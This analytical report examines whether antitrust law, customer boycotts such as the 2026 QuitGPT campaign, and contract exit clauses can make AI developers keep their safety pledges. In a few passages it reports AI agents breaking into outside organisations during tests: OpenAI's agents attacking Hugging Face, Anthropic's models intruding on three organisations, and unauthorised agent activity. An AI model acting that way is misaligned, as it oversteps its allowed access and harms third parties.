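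Despite its victory, the federation settled with X on 29 July 2026 and promised not to revive the alliance, according to *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (Holt, 2026). In August, X asked a court to reinstate its claims against ten of the advertisers, calling the episode an "unusually brazen group boycott" (MediaPost, *Musk Urges Court To Revive 'Brazen' Suit Against 10 Advertisers*, 2026). A higher court could still reverse Boyle's decision.

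Her reasoning would help AI customers who had nothing to gain from weaker competition among developers. A developer that lost their business would suffer a loss, but perhaps not one that antitrust law compensates. The alliance's fate is less encouraging, because it shut down two days after the complaint arrived and the ruling in the advertisers' favour took another nineteen months.

### Why regulators objected to the standard itself

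Government enforcers do not have to show that they were injured, so Boyle's reasoning does not bar them from bringing cases. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursued the agencies that buy ad space for clients.

The FTC's action began with Omnicom, an agency group that wanted to buy its rival Interpublic for $13.5 billion. The FTC alleged that agencies had coordinated, partly through industry associations, on where not to advertise. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, set out the argument in its critique of the order, including the step that a boycott would be easier to organise with fewer agencies left after the merger. In September, the FTC (2025) approved a final order that stops Omnicom from withholding advertising because of a publisher's political or ideological viewpoint, unless a client expressly tells it to do so for the client's own advertising.

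In April 2026 the FTC and eight states sued three more agency groups, Dentsu, Publicis and WPP's GroupM, and settled with them the same day. According to the complaint, the agencies had agreed in 2018 on a common brand safety floor. The FTC argued that they should have competed to offer clients better and cheaper ways to avoid harmful content (Legal Newsline, *FTC takes action against ad giants for avoiding certain sites*). Without admitting or denying wrongdoing, the agencies accepted ten-year orders that bar them from setting common brand safety standards or using exclusion lists (CNA, *Big ad agencies settle US FTC probe into alleged boycott*). Havas settled in June, the last of the six largest groups to do so (MediaPost, *FTC: Havas Settles Political Bias 'Unlawful Collusion' Allegations*, 2026).

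Everyone settled, so no court tested the FTC's argument. Only one commissioner voted for the April complaint, because the other had recused himself. The orders also concern political content, which a standard for testing AI models would not normally involve. But the FTC's competition argument could apply to any group of rivals that adopts one safety standard and stops offering alternatives. In Omnicom's case, the FTC left each client free to decide for itself to withhold advertising, so it was not objecting to the refusal itself.

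### The insurers' climate alliance

A warning letter did similar damage to the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance. Eight large insurers and reinsurers, including AXA, Allianz, Munich Re and Swiss Re, founded it in July 2021 with the support of the United Nations Environment Programme. Members promised that the activities they insured would reach net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. At its peak the alliance had about thirty members.

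Munich Re left the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance at the end of March 2023, citing antitrust risk, and Zurich and Hannover Re followed in April. On 15 May, 23 state attorneys general sent members a letter saying that their commitments appeared to violate federal and state antitrust law and asking for information and documents. Within about two weeks, AXA, Allianz, Swiss Re, Lloyd's of London, Tokio Marine and others had left. In July the alliance stopped requiring members to set targets, and in 2024 the UN replaced it with a looser forum.

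No court heard the attorneys general's case. They could have argued that rival insurers with common climate targets were agreeing to sell less cover to oil and gas companies, which would raise its price. The insurers could have answered that each member set its own targets and chose its own clients, and that the alliance's rules didn't require anyone to drop a customer. That was a reasonable defence against a charge of boycott, but a weaker one against the charge that rivals had agreed to restrict what they sold, because the targets would have been pointless if they didn't affect whom members insured.

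Three large members had left before the letter arrived, so it was not the only cause. All of them could pursue climate goals alone, and membership offered too little to justify a legal fight in several US states. An alliance of AI customers would probably lose members in the same way unless they valued membership more than the insurers did.

### When a refusal to deal breaks US law

The main US rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that decides by itself to stop buying from a developer has made no agreement, even if a hundred others separately decide the same after reading the same news. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a conspiracy claim based on similar behaviour must also include facts that suggest an agreement.

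But an agreement does not have to be written down. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, proposing limits on how cheaper cinemas could show their films. Each distributor could see that the other seven had received it. All eight accepted its main demands in at least some cities, and the Court found a conspiracy because each had joined knowing that the plan depended on the others taking part. If an organiser's letter leads AI customers to expect each other to refuse to deal with a developer, as Greif's traders expected each other to refuse, it could likewise be used as evidence of an agreement.

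Once there is an agreement, courts use one of two tests. They treat some kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, which means they condemn them without examining the effects. They judge the rest under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, points out that the choice of test usually decides the case.

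The Court was harshest in *Fashion Originators' Guild* (1941). Dress designers wanted to stop other manufacturers from copying their designs, which had little legal protection at the time. They agreed not to sell to any shop that stocked copies, and about 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate. The guild sent shoppers to inspect stores, ran tribunals to decide what counted as a copy, audited its own members and fined those who broke the rules. This gave it most of what a medieval merchant guild needed to make an embargo work. The Court held the scheme illegal and did not let the guild defend itself by showing that copying was wrong. The Court objected in particular to a private body making its own rules and punishing people who broke them.

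*Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) narrowed the rule. A buying cooperative of about a hundred office-supply retailers had expelled a member without a hearing, and the Court held that such an expulsion is not automatically illegal. Per se treatment generally requires that the group have market power or control something the excluded firm needs to compete. A year later, in a case about dentists who refused to send X-rays to insurers, the Court added that it had mostly limited per se treatment to boycotts meant to stop suppliers or customers from dealing with one of the group's competitors.

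A good cause is a defence only in limited circumstances. In *Claiborne Hardware* (1982), Black residents of a Mississippi county had boycotted white merchants to demand racial equality, and the merchants had won damages in the state courts. The Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution's protection of free speech covered the peaceful boycott. In *Superior Court Trial Lawyers* (1990), about a hundred lawyers in Washington had refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. They argued that higher pay would improve the representation. The Court held the boycott illegal per se because the lawyers stood to gain from the higher fees.

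Safety is also a difficult defence. The engineers in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978) said their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings, but the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the decision may bar courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Buyers can still argue that an unsafe AI model is a worse product, since courts do consider quality.

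A 1945 law partly exempts insurers from federal antitrust law by leaving much of their business to the states, but the exemption does not cover boycotts. In *Hartford Fire* (1993), several states accused insurers and reinsurers of jointly forcing changes to a standard liability policy. The Court said that insurers may jointly insist on certain terms for a policy without it being a boycott, but that it becomes one if they refuse unrelated cover to force acceptance of those terms. Insurers that jointly excluded AI losses from a liability policy would therefore face less legal risk than insurers that jointly refused to cover a developer's offices until it published its test results. The Court also applied US law to reinsurers in London because they meant to affect the American market and did.

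### Ten buyers and a broken framework

Suppose ten large banks, retailers and hospital groups agree to stop buying from an AI developer if an independent auditor finds that the developer broke its safety framework. None of the ten sells AI models. The auditor finds a breach, and all ten stop buying.

They clearly have an agreement, so its legality would depend on the second step. They are the developer's customers, not its competitors, and they are not trying to help one of its rivals. A court would therefore probably apply the rule of reason and look first at their market power. If they provide 15% of the developer's revenue but account for only 3% of all spending on AI models, they could hurt the developer without having much power over the market. The developer would argue for a narrower market, such as models for banks, where their share would be larger. The banks among them also compete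 with each other, so a plaintiff could say they had agreed not to use a better model to compete.

The ten would have a reasonable chance of winning, but they couldn't be sure of it before they acted. A private plaintiff that wins an antitrust case receives three times its losses, and each defendant can be liable for the whole sum. Their legal departments would be aware of this risk long before the auditor found anything.

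Small changes to the plan make a large difference:

| What the buyers do | Likely risk under US law |
|---|---|
| Each reads a public audit and decides alone | Low, if they have not made a private arrangement |
| Each negotiates its own right to cancel after an adverse audit | Low, even if they start from the same published model clause |
| They adopt a common standard and each decides what to do about a breach | Low to moderate, and higher if they compete in applying it |
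| All ten promise to leave after an adverse audit | Moderate, because a court would have to weigh the effects |
| They also demand lower prices | High, because they would be fixing a price together |
| Rival developers join, or the ten punish companies that keep buying | High, because this resembles the dress designers' scheme |

Writing a common standard carries antitrust risk. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards body's meeting to make it vote against plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held that they could be liable, and said that courts tolerate private standards when fair procedures keep interested companies from biasing them. A standard for AI developers would be easier to defend if people with no stake in a competing developer wrote it and applied it to every developer.

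The legally safer versions are also weaker threats, because buyers who decide separately cannot promise each other to leave, and each risks being the only one that does. A public audit with a clear result reduces this problem because all of them learn of the breach on the same day. A buyer can also announce in advance that it will leave after an adverse finding, whatever the others do. It should avoid saying that it will leave only if they do, because that sounds like an offer to make an agreement. Punishing buyers who stay would be the surest way to prevent free-riding, but it is also the step most likely to make the arrangement illegal.

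European law leads to a similar result by a different route. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty bans agreements whose purpose or effect is to restrict competition, and the European Commission normally treats collective boycotts as restrictive in purpose. Companies can escape the ban by showing that their agreement brings benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition only as far as necessary and leaves enough competition in place. Guidelines from 2023 are more lenient towards shared sustainability standards that are voluntary and open to all, but nobody has tested whether AI safety would qualify. Agreements to be less safe are also at risk. The Commission has fined carmakers about a billion dollars for agreeing not to clean emissions better than the law required, a case that Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* recalls in its report on the AI companies.

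### Developers policing one another

Other developers would be best at recognising a breach, since they understand the tests and can often tell when a rival's account of its model is implausible. They would also face the greatest legal risk, because they compete directly with the company they would be punishing.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some work on it. The other developers would learn of the result and pause related work too, while researchers studied the danger and devised safeguards. Work would resume once the safeguards met agreed thresholds. Although this collective pause is not a punishment, it would remove one reason for breaking a pledge to pause, because the developer that stopped would no longer fall behind the rest.

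Alaga and Schuett described four ways to run the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with each other, hire the same auditor and give it the power to make them pause, or obey a law requiring them to pause. They recognised that antitrust law could be an obstacle. A contract among rivals to stop work is the riskiest, since a court could see it as an agreement to produce less. A shared auditor reduces the risk only a little if every developer signs up because the others have. A legal requirement avoids most of the risk, since each developer would be obeying the state.

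The issue became urgent in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down and suggested that the US government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) publicly supported him the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies, claiming that these statements were part of an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026) noted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that the subscribers do not object to any company slowing down alone. In November a judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. That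 decision was procedural and gives little indication of whether publicly agreeing with an essay can amount to a conspiracy.

Lawyers disagree about how a joint slowdown would fare under antitrust law. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the companies had created a problem for themselves by talking about slowing down. He said they could have agreed on safety tests instead, which would have delayed releases. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output in the long run and is lawful. Bergmayer's approach looks safer because a court can compare a test with the danger it is meant to detect, whereas a general promise to slow down has no obvious limit.

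US officials have shown little interest in an antitrust exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek one while lobbying for regulation (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected that a few companies would write the rules for everyone. OpenAI said it needed no waiver to discuss safety with its rivals. But by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

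Official guidance seems more likely. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who leads the antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern, and that his department was considering new guidance. Companies can already ask the department to review a plan in advance. Under a 2014 policy statement, sharing technical information about cyber threats is also unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts preferred such guidance to an exemption. But guidance only covers what the agencies will do, and it would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit.

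Only one exemption has made visible progress, a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff to let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Their text went into the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Congress was still negotiating the bill at the start of December 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). As reported, the proposal would let developers warn each other about a dangerous model, but it would not protect an agreement to pause or an agreement among customers to stop buying.

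## Customers: the 2026 boycott of ChatGPT and the business buyers

Customers have already tried once to punish an AI developer together. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks, and a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions in protest. OpenAI changed the contract within days, but ChatGPT ended the year with far more users and subscribers than it had before the boycott. Business customers could do a developer much more damage, but they do not appear to have organised.

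### What the boycott was about

QuitGPT began about a month before the Pentagon deal. Dozens of left-leaning teenagers and people in their twenties started it in late January, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. They objected to donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Trump. They also objected that US immigration authorities used a tool built on an OpenAI model to screen job applicants' résumés.

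OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon gave the boycotters a much bigger grievance. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and on 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours. QuitGPT accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of endangering everyone "for the sake of his company's profits", Farrant reported for Euronews in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (2026). The campaign recommended other chatbots, including Claude and Gemini, and planned a protest outside OpenAI's headquarters.

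None of these complaints concerned OpenAI's safety framework. The company had not missed a deadline or released a model that it should have held back under its own rules. The boycott is therefore evidence of how customers react to conduct they find objectionable, but only indirect evidence of how they would react to a broken safety pledge. Anyone who moved to Anthropic's Claude on principle was moving to a developer that had weakened the industry's best-known safety pledge that same week, by dropping its policy's promise to pause.

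### How many people took part

QuitGPT published large and fast-growing totals, but they did not always count the same thing.

| When, in 2026 | Organisers' figure | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| By 12 February | 17,000 | People who signed up on the website |
| February, before the deal | 700,000 | Pledges to cancel a subscription |
| Late February, before the deal | 1.2 million | Apparently anyone who ticked any box on the website |
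| 2 March | 1.5 million | Cancellations, shares on social media and sign-ups |
| Early March | 2.5 million | Cancellations, pledges to stop and shares |
| Later in the year | 4.5 million | People who joined through social media or the petition |

The 2.5 million figure became the best known. KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reported it with the organisers' definition, which included people who had only shared news of the boycott and may never have paid for ChatGPT. But Mint, an Indian newspaper, presented it as the number of users who had pledged to boycott ChatGPT since the deal.

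Nearly half of the 2.5 million had joined before there was a deal to protest. In *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter put the total at 1.2 million while Anthropic was still considering the Pentagon's ultimatum. Another noticed that visitors to the website could tick several boxes, only one of which said they had cancelled, and that the total seemed to include everyone who ticked any box.

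The figure of 700,000 pledges to cancel is too old to show how many of the 2.5 million went on to cancel. Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT* (2026) reported it in February, and the historian Rutger Bregman was quoting it before the Pentagon deal. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) repeated it in mid-June as if it were current.

The organisers estimate that they directly caused far fewer cancellations, just over 200,000. They gave this figure in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information. Psst.org had not verified it. If all of these people paid $20 a month, OpenAI lost about $4 million a month, or about 0.2% of its revenue, which was probably around $1.9 billion a month, judging by the growth rates it later gave investors. The organisers also said they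 had cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, but the company's shares do not trade on an exchange, so nobody could have observed such a fall.

### What happened to the app

Better evidence comes from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates how people use mobile apps. US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Daily uninstalls from that Saturday until 3 March averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days. One-star reviews also multiplied.

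Sensor Tower published the percentages without the number of people behind them, and deleting an app does not by itself cancel a subscription. The effect on use was much smaller. The number of people in the US who opened the app fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, though some of that may have been an ordinary weekend dip. It was down only 2% from the previous week. Worldwide, daily use rose 3% on the Monday.

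Claude gained more visibly. It reached first place in Apple's US App Store on 28 February, and on 2 March, for the first time, more Americans downloaded it than ChatGPT. But it had already climbed about a hundred places between 28 January, when it ranked 124th, and 22 February, several days before the dispute came to a head. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still sixty times as large as Claude's.

### What OpenAI changed

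On 2 March, OpenAI announced that it and the Pentagon had added language to their agreement. The new text, quoted in The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*, bars the Pentagon from deliberately using OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking people with personal data bought from commercial sellers. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

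Axios' *Scoop: OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides had not formally signed the new language. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's muddled statements that week had only raised more questions about how far the company would go to please the government. Altman conceded that the timing of the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

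The backlash clearly had some influence on the change Altman announced, but cancelled subscriptions probably had little. He announced it two days after the surge in uninstalls, before most of the people who had just cancelled would have missed a monthly payment. Bad publicity takes effect faster than lost revenue, and the organisers also credited pressure from OpenAI's employees.

QuitGPT did not call off the boycott. It wanted OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to political funds backed by the technology industry, and it wanted the company to bar the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. The organisers said they would stop only after someone verified that OpenAI had met these demands. Clear demands give a company a reason to give way, but meeting these depended partly on how executives spent their own money, which OpenAI said was a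 personal matter.

### Why the later growth does not settle the question

In February, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users, more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). By December, it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying ChatGPT users across consumer and business plans, according to an announcement reported in Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Paying users had therefore increased by roughly 70%.

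The boycott did not stop this growth, but the totals do not show whether ChatGPT would have grown faster without it. OpenAI released new models and products during the year, cut prices and expanded abroad, and any of these could have hidden the loss of several hundred thousand subscribers. Claude's growth does not isolate the boycott's effect either. Its monthly app users rose 640% in the year to June, against 62% for ChatGPT, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026), but Claude started from a much smaller base and had improved a great deal.

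A proper test would compare the change in cancellations after 28 February among US subscribers with the change in countries where the deal got little coverage. OpenAI has these figures but has not published them.

One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion asked whether giving up the free version of ChatGPT would hurt OpenAI, since the company would save the cost of answering that person's questions. OpenAI might still suffer if investors took fewer users as a bad sign. But a boycott that counts free users and subscribers together can look large and cost the developer almost nothing.

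Consumers meet one of the conditions for a believable threat very well, because each can leave without losing much. Switching takes minutes and several rivals are about as good. But only a small share of them left, and nobody had a way to pressure those who stayed.

### Have any business customers left?

An organisation's contract can be worth thousands of individual subscriptions. A QuitGPT supporter at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures urging the university to cancel a contract that the campaign says costs more than $1 million a year. About 4,200 people on the $20-a-month plan pay that much in a year.

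Large companies spend far more than individual consumers. One Anthropic investor described revenue from AI agents as following an "extreme power law", in which the biggest customers provide an unusually high share of sales (Mint's *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*). Within those companies, a small number of software engineers account for much of the spending. The concentration of sales among big customers should make a boycott threat easier to organise, since a few dozen buyers could matter more than millions of consumers.

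None of them appears to have used that power over a safety pledge. No business is publicly known to have suspended or dropped Anthropic because it weakened its policy in February, or OpenAI because its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and no group of businesses is known to have threatened to. In October, OpenAI said it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving unauthorised activity by its agents (Reuters, *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity*, Business Standard, 2026), but no customers publicly left in response.

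Some buyers may have cut back or left despite this null result. Companies seldom announce cancelled software contracts, and a cautious buyer might have moved some of its work to another model without telling anyone. But a sanction works partly because other developers see it, and a quiet departure would not warn them.

The advice to technology managers supports the same conclusion. After Anthropic's policy change, TechTarget's *What CIOs can learn from Anthropic's safety pullback* (2026) collected the views of consultants and analysts. Dion Hinchliffe of Futurum Research told companies to separate their own AI rules from any supplier's policy, to treat model risk "as a portfolio issue", and to run their own monitoring and audits whatever the developer does. This is sensible advice for a company that wants to protect itself, but a company that follows it no longer relies on the developer's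 pledge and so has little reason to punish anyone for breaking it.

### Revenue before and after the incidents

If many large customers had left, the loss might show up in revenue, but the available figures are patchy. Some are run rates, meaning a recent month's or quarter's revenue extended to a full year, and several come from anonymous sources.

| Period, in 2026 | What happened | Revenue reported | Origin of the figure |
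|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Anthropic weakened its policy; the ChatGPT boycott peaked at the end of the quarter's second month | Anthropic's run rate more than tripled from $9 billion | Estimates by You and Bye |
| April to June | First full quarter after both events | OpenAI's revenue rose 18%; Anthropic's rose more than 140% | OpenAI: press report; Anthropic: the company |
| July to September | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50%, to $10 billion; Anthropic's rose about 45%, to about $17 billion | OpenAI: unnamed source, later its finance chief; Anthropic: the company |
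| End of September | OpenAI had paused some of its training over safety | OpenAI's annual recurring revenue neared $70 billion | Unnamed sources |

The early run rates come from the research group Epoch AI, which compiled them in *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). The third-quarter figures come from a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and OpenAI's second-quarter growth comes from Business Today's *OpenAI's revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering*. Nothing suggests that anyone has audited OpenAI's numbers, and companies normally publish quarterly figures without a full audit. The two developers' totals are hard to compare because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI leaves out the cloud companies' share.

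The $70 billion figure needs particular caution. *Scoop: OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Mills, 2026) attributed it to people familiar with the company's finances, who also said business sales had more than doubled since July. But a run rate of $70 billion means $5.8 billion a month, more than half of what OpenAI earned in the whole quarter. The figure may include signed contracts that customers had not yet started paying for. Six weeks later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) put the run rate near $50 billion.

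By any of these figures, OpenAI's business sales grew quickly in the months after its agents broke into another company. Discounts and new models helped. Customers may have disliked the July break-in, but not enough to turn down a cheaper and better product.

A boycott organiser could cite only the second quarter, the first full one after the Pentagon deal, when OpenAI grew much more slowly than Anthropic. But demand for Claude's programming tools was rising fast at the same time, which is a simpler explanation. Anthropic's growth does not show whether buyers mind a weakened pledge, because the company dropped its promise to pause within a few days of defying the Pentagon. Customers who approved of its defiance could have outnumbered those who cared about the pledge.

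### Why a business buyer stays

Businesses can switch AI developers more easily than they used to. Many companies already use models from several developers, and a programmer can move a well-designed application to a different model by changing the application's connection. Bret Greenstein of the consultancy West Monroe, who has moved clients among ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, told TechTarget that the platforms are roughly equivalent for most users. The choice comes down to cost, risk and the trouble of changing. Tools that employees use directly, such as Claude Code, are much harder to replace because people have built their working habits around them.

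The companies that spend the most are also the least willing to use a weaker model. Suppose a software company employs 500 engineers at $200,000 a year each, and the next-best model would make them 2% less productive. Switching would cost the company $2 million a year in lost work, plus the expense of making the change. It would pay all of this itself but share any gain in safety with everyone, including its competitors.

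A buyer might accept the cost if the broken pledge put its own business in danger. So far, others have suffered most of the damage. In July, OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, not while working for a paying customer. A bank that used ChatGPT to summarise documents had no obvious reason to expect similar damage.

A business that left OpenAI would also have to find a better supplier. A bank that left over the attack might have gone to Anthropic, which disclosed in the same month that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. If every major developer has a similar record, switching costs money without rewarding any of them for keeping its word. Buyers could still favour the developer that reported its failure soonest or let outsiders investigate.

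Businesses do switch AI models to save money. According to Mint, many heavy users have begun moving to cheaper ones, and OpenAI cut prices to win customers from Anthropic. So buyers can leave, and developers notice when they do. But individual buyers lack a reason to respond to a broken safety pledge as readily as they respond to a lower price.

### Questionnaires, audit rights and exit clauses

A buyer can write a safety pledge into its purchasing with three common tools. It can use each of them without coordinating with other buyers, which keeps the antitrust risk low.

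The easiest measure for a business buyer is a questionnaire. Before signing, the buyer asks the developer which version of its safety framework is in force, which models it covers, who tested those models and whether the company has departed from the framework in the past year. The developer is assessing itself, so its answers may be flattering. But a written answer to a customer is more precise than a public promise, and if it is false, the customer may have a legal claim for misrepresentation.

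Audit rights let the buyer, or someone acting for it, check whether a developer has kept its safety pledges. Large software suppliers rarely let each customer inspect their offices. Instead, they usually hire an independent auditor and send every customer the same report. These reports normally cover matters such as data security and system access. They do not establish whether a developer tested its model for the ability to help make a biological weapon, or released it despite a bad result. Buyers would have to ask for a separate audit of the safety framework, but one audit could serve all of them.

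An exit clause lets the buyer leave before the contract ends. This matters most to large customers, who often promise to spend a minimum amount in exchange for a discount and would otherwise have to pay for a service they no longer use. A clause tied to a developer's framework might allow the buyer to cancel without penalty, and recover any unused prepayment, if:

- an independent auditor finds that the developer released a model without the safeguards its framework required;
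- the developer weakens named parts of the framework with less than six months' notice;
- the developer is more than thirty days late in publishing a report or framework it promised by a fixed date.

The contract should attach the framework as it stood on the day of signing. Otherwise the customer's protection would change whenever the developer revised the framework.

xAI published its finished framework three months after its own deadline, so a customer with such a clause could have left. A customer of Anthropic could probably have used the second condition in February 2026. The clause might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because it is not clear that OpenAI broke any part of its framework. A buyer worried about that kind of event would need another condition, such as a right to leave if the developer's systems break into a third party's network, even if this doesn't breach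 the framework.

Many businesses also buy Anthropic's models through a cloud company. Their contract may be with the cloud company, which made no safety pledge of its own. The buyer would then have to persuade the cloud company to accept an exit clause based on Anthropic's conduct, or at least to let the buyer spend the money on a different model.

Even a good clause only permits the buyer to leave. The buyer may prefer to stay and use the threat of leaving to get a lower price. That still costs the developer money, but it can treat the loss as one more discount. The threat would be stronger if the buyer kept a second model ready, so that it could move a stated share of its spending within weeks.

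### How much revenue would have to leave

Whether any of this deters a developer depends on what it gains by breaking the pledge. A rough calculation can compare that gain with the loss, measuring both in months of the developer's current revenue and assuming that every dollar of revenue brings the same profit.

Let *s* be the share of revenue that leaves, *T* the number of months it stays away, and *p* the developer's estimate of the chance that customers will carry out the threat. Let *G* be the gain from releasing a model early. The threat outweighs the gain if:

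*p* × *s* × *T* > *G*

Suppose a developer has revenue of $10 billion a quarter, as OpenAI did in the third quarter of 2026. By skipping tests that its framework requires, it can release a model three months early. If the new model raises revenue by 15% during those three months, the developer gains $1.5 billion.

Some of the customers who came for the new model will probably stay after rivals catch up. If they raise the developer's revenue by 5% for another two years, the gain rises by 0.05 × 24 = 1.2 months of revenue, to 1.65 months or $5.5 billion. The table shows how many months customers would have to stay away to cancel each gain. In the last column, the developer also thinks there is only an even chance that customers will leave at all.

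| Share of revenue that leaves | Gain lasts three months | Gain partly lasts two more years | Same, with a 50% chance that customers leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22.5 | 82.5 | 165 |
| 5% | 9 | 33 | 66 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 16.5 | 33 |
| 15% | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| 20% | 2.3 | 8.3 | 16.5 |

The ten buyers in the antitrust example, who provided 15% of a developer's revenue, would therefore have to stop buying for three months if the advantage from an early release were brief and the developer believed they would hold out. If the advantage lasted and the developer doubted them, they would need almost two years. Few companies would give up a better model for that long. The 200,000 subscribers QuitGPT claims to have won over would need about 31 years to offset even the smallest of these gains.

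All of the assumptions are open to dispute, and the result depends most on how long the advantage lasts. A release is worth far more than $5.5 billion if it draws in customers who never leave or helps the developer build its next model sooner. But skipping the tests might gain only a few weeks. With a one-month head start and no lasting advantage, *G* falls to 0.15, and customers who provide 5% of revenue would have to leave for only three months.

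Rapid growth makes lost revenue easier to bear. OpenAI's revenue grew by about half in the third quarter. If customers had taken 10% of that quarter's revenue elsewhere, it would still have grown by about 35%, and OpenAI's managers could have reported strong growth to investors.

Investors might still take such a loss seriously. They valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in its latest funding round, about 31 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter pace. If they believed OpenAI had permanently lost a tenth of its revenue and cut the valuation in proportion, the company would be worth $125 billion less. A developer about to raise money or go public has the most to fear from such a cut. But investors would value a lasting gain from the early release in the same way, so their reaction strengthens the threat only if they expect the lost customers to stay away longer than the new ones stay.

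The calculation also leaves out sales that could replace the lost business. A developer that is short of computing power can resell the capacity its departing customers were using, perhaps within days. Unlike customers, the companies that supply the computing power can prevent this.

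## Cloud, chip and capital suppliers

Cloud companies look like the strongest candidates to enforce a safety pledge, because developers need computing power to train new models and serve their customers, and few companies can supply enough of it. But several cloud companies own shares in the developers and have sold them capacity years in advance, so they would lose a great deal by punishing a developer.

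### Who supplies whom

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates of how much computing power each frontier developer used, from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), with its information on suppliers. Computing power is measured as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work.

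| Developer | Computing power used, December 2025 | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon and Google, joined in 2026 by SpaceX |
| Meta | 1.00 million | Mostly its own, with some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | Mostly its own |

These figures are rough. Google DeepMind's could be between 1.0 and 2.5 million, because Google does not publish how it divides its chips between its own researchers and its cloud customers.

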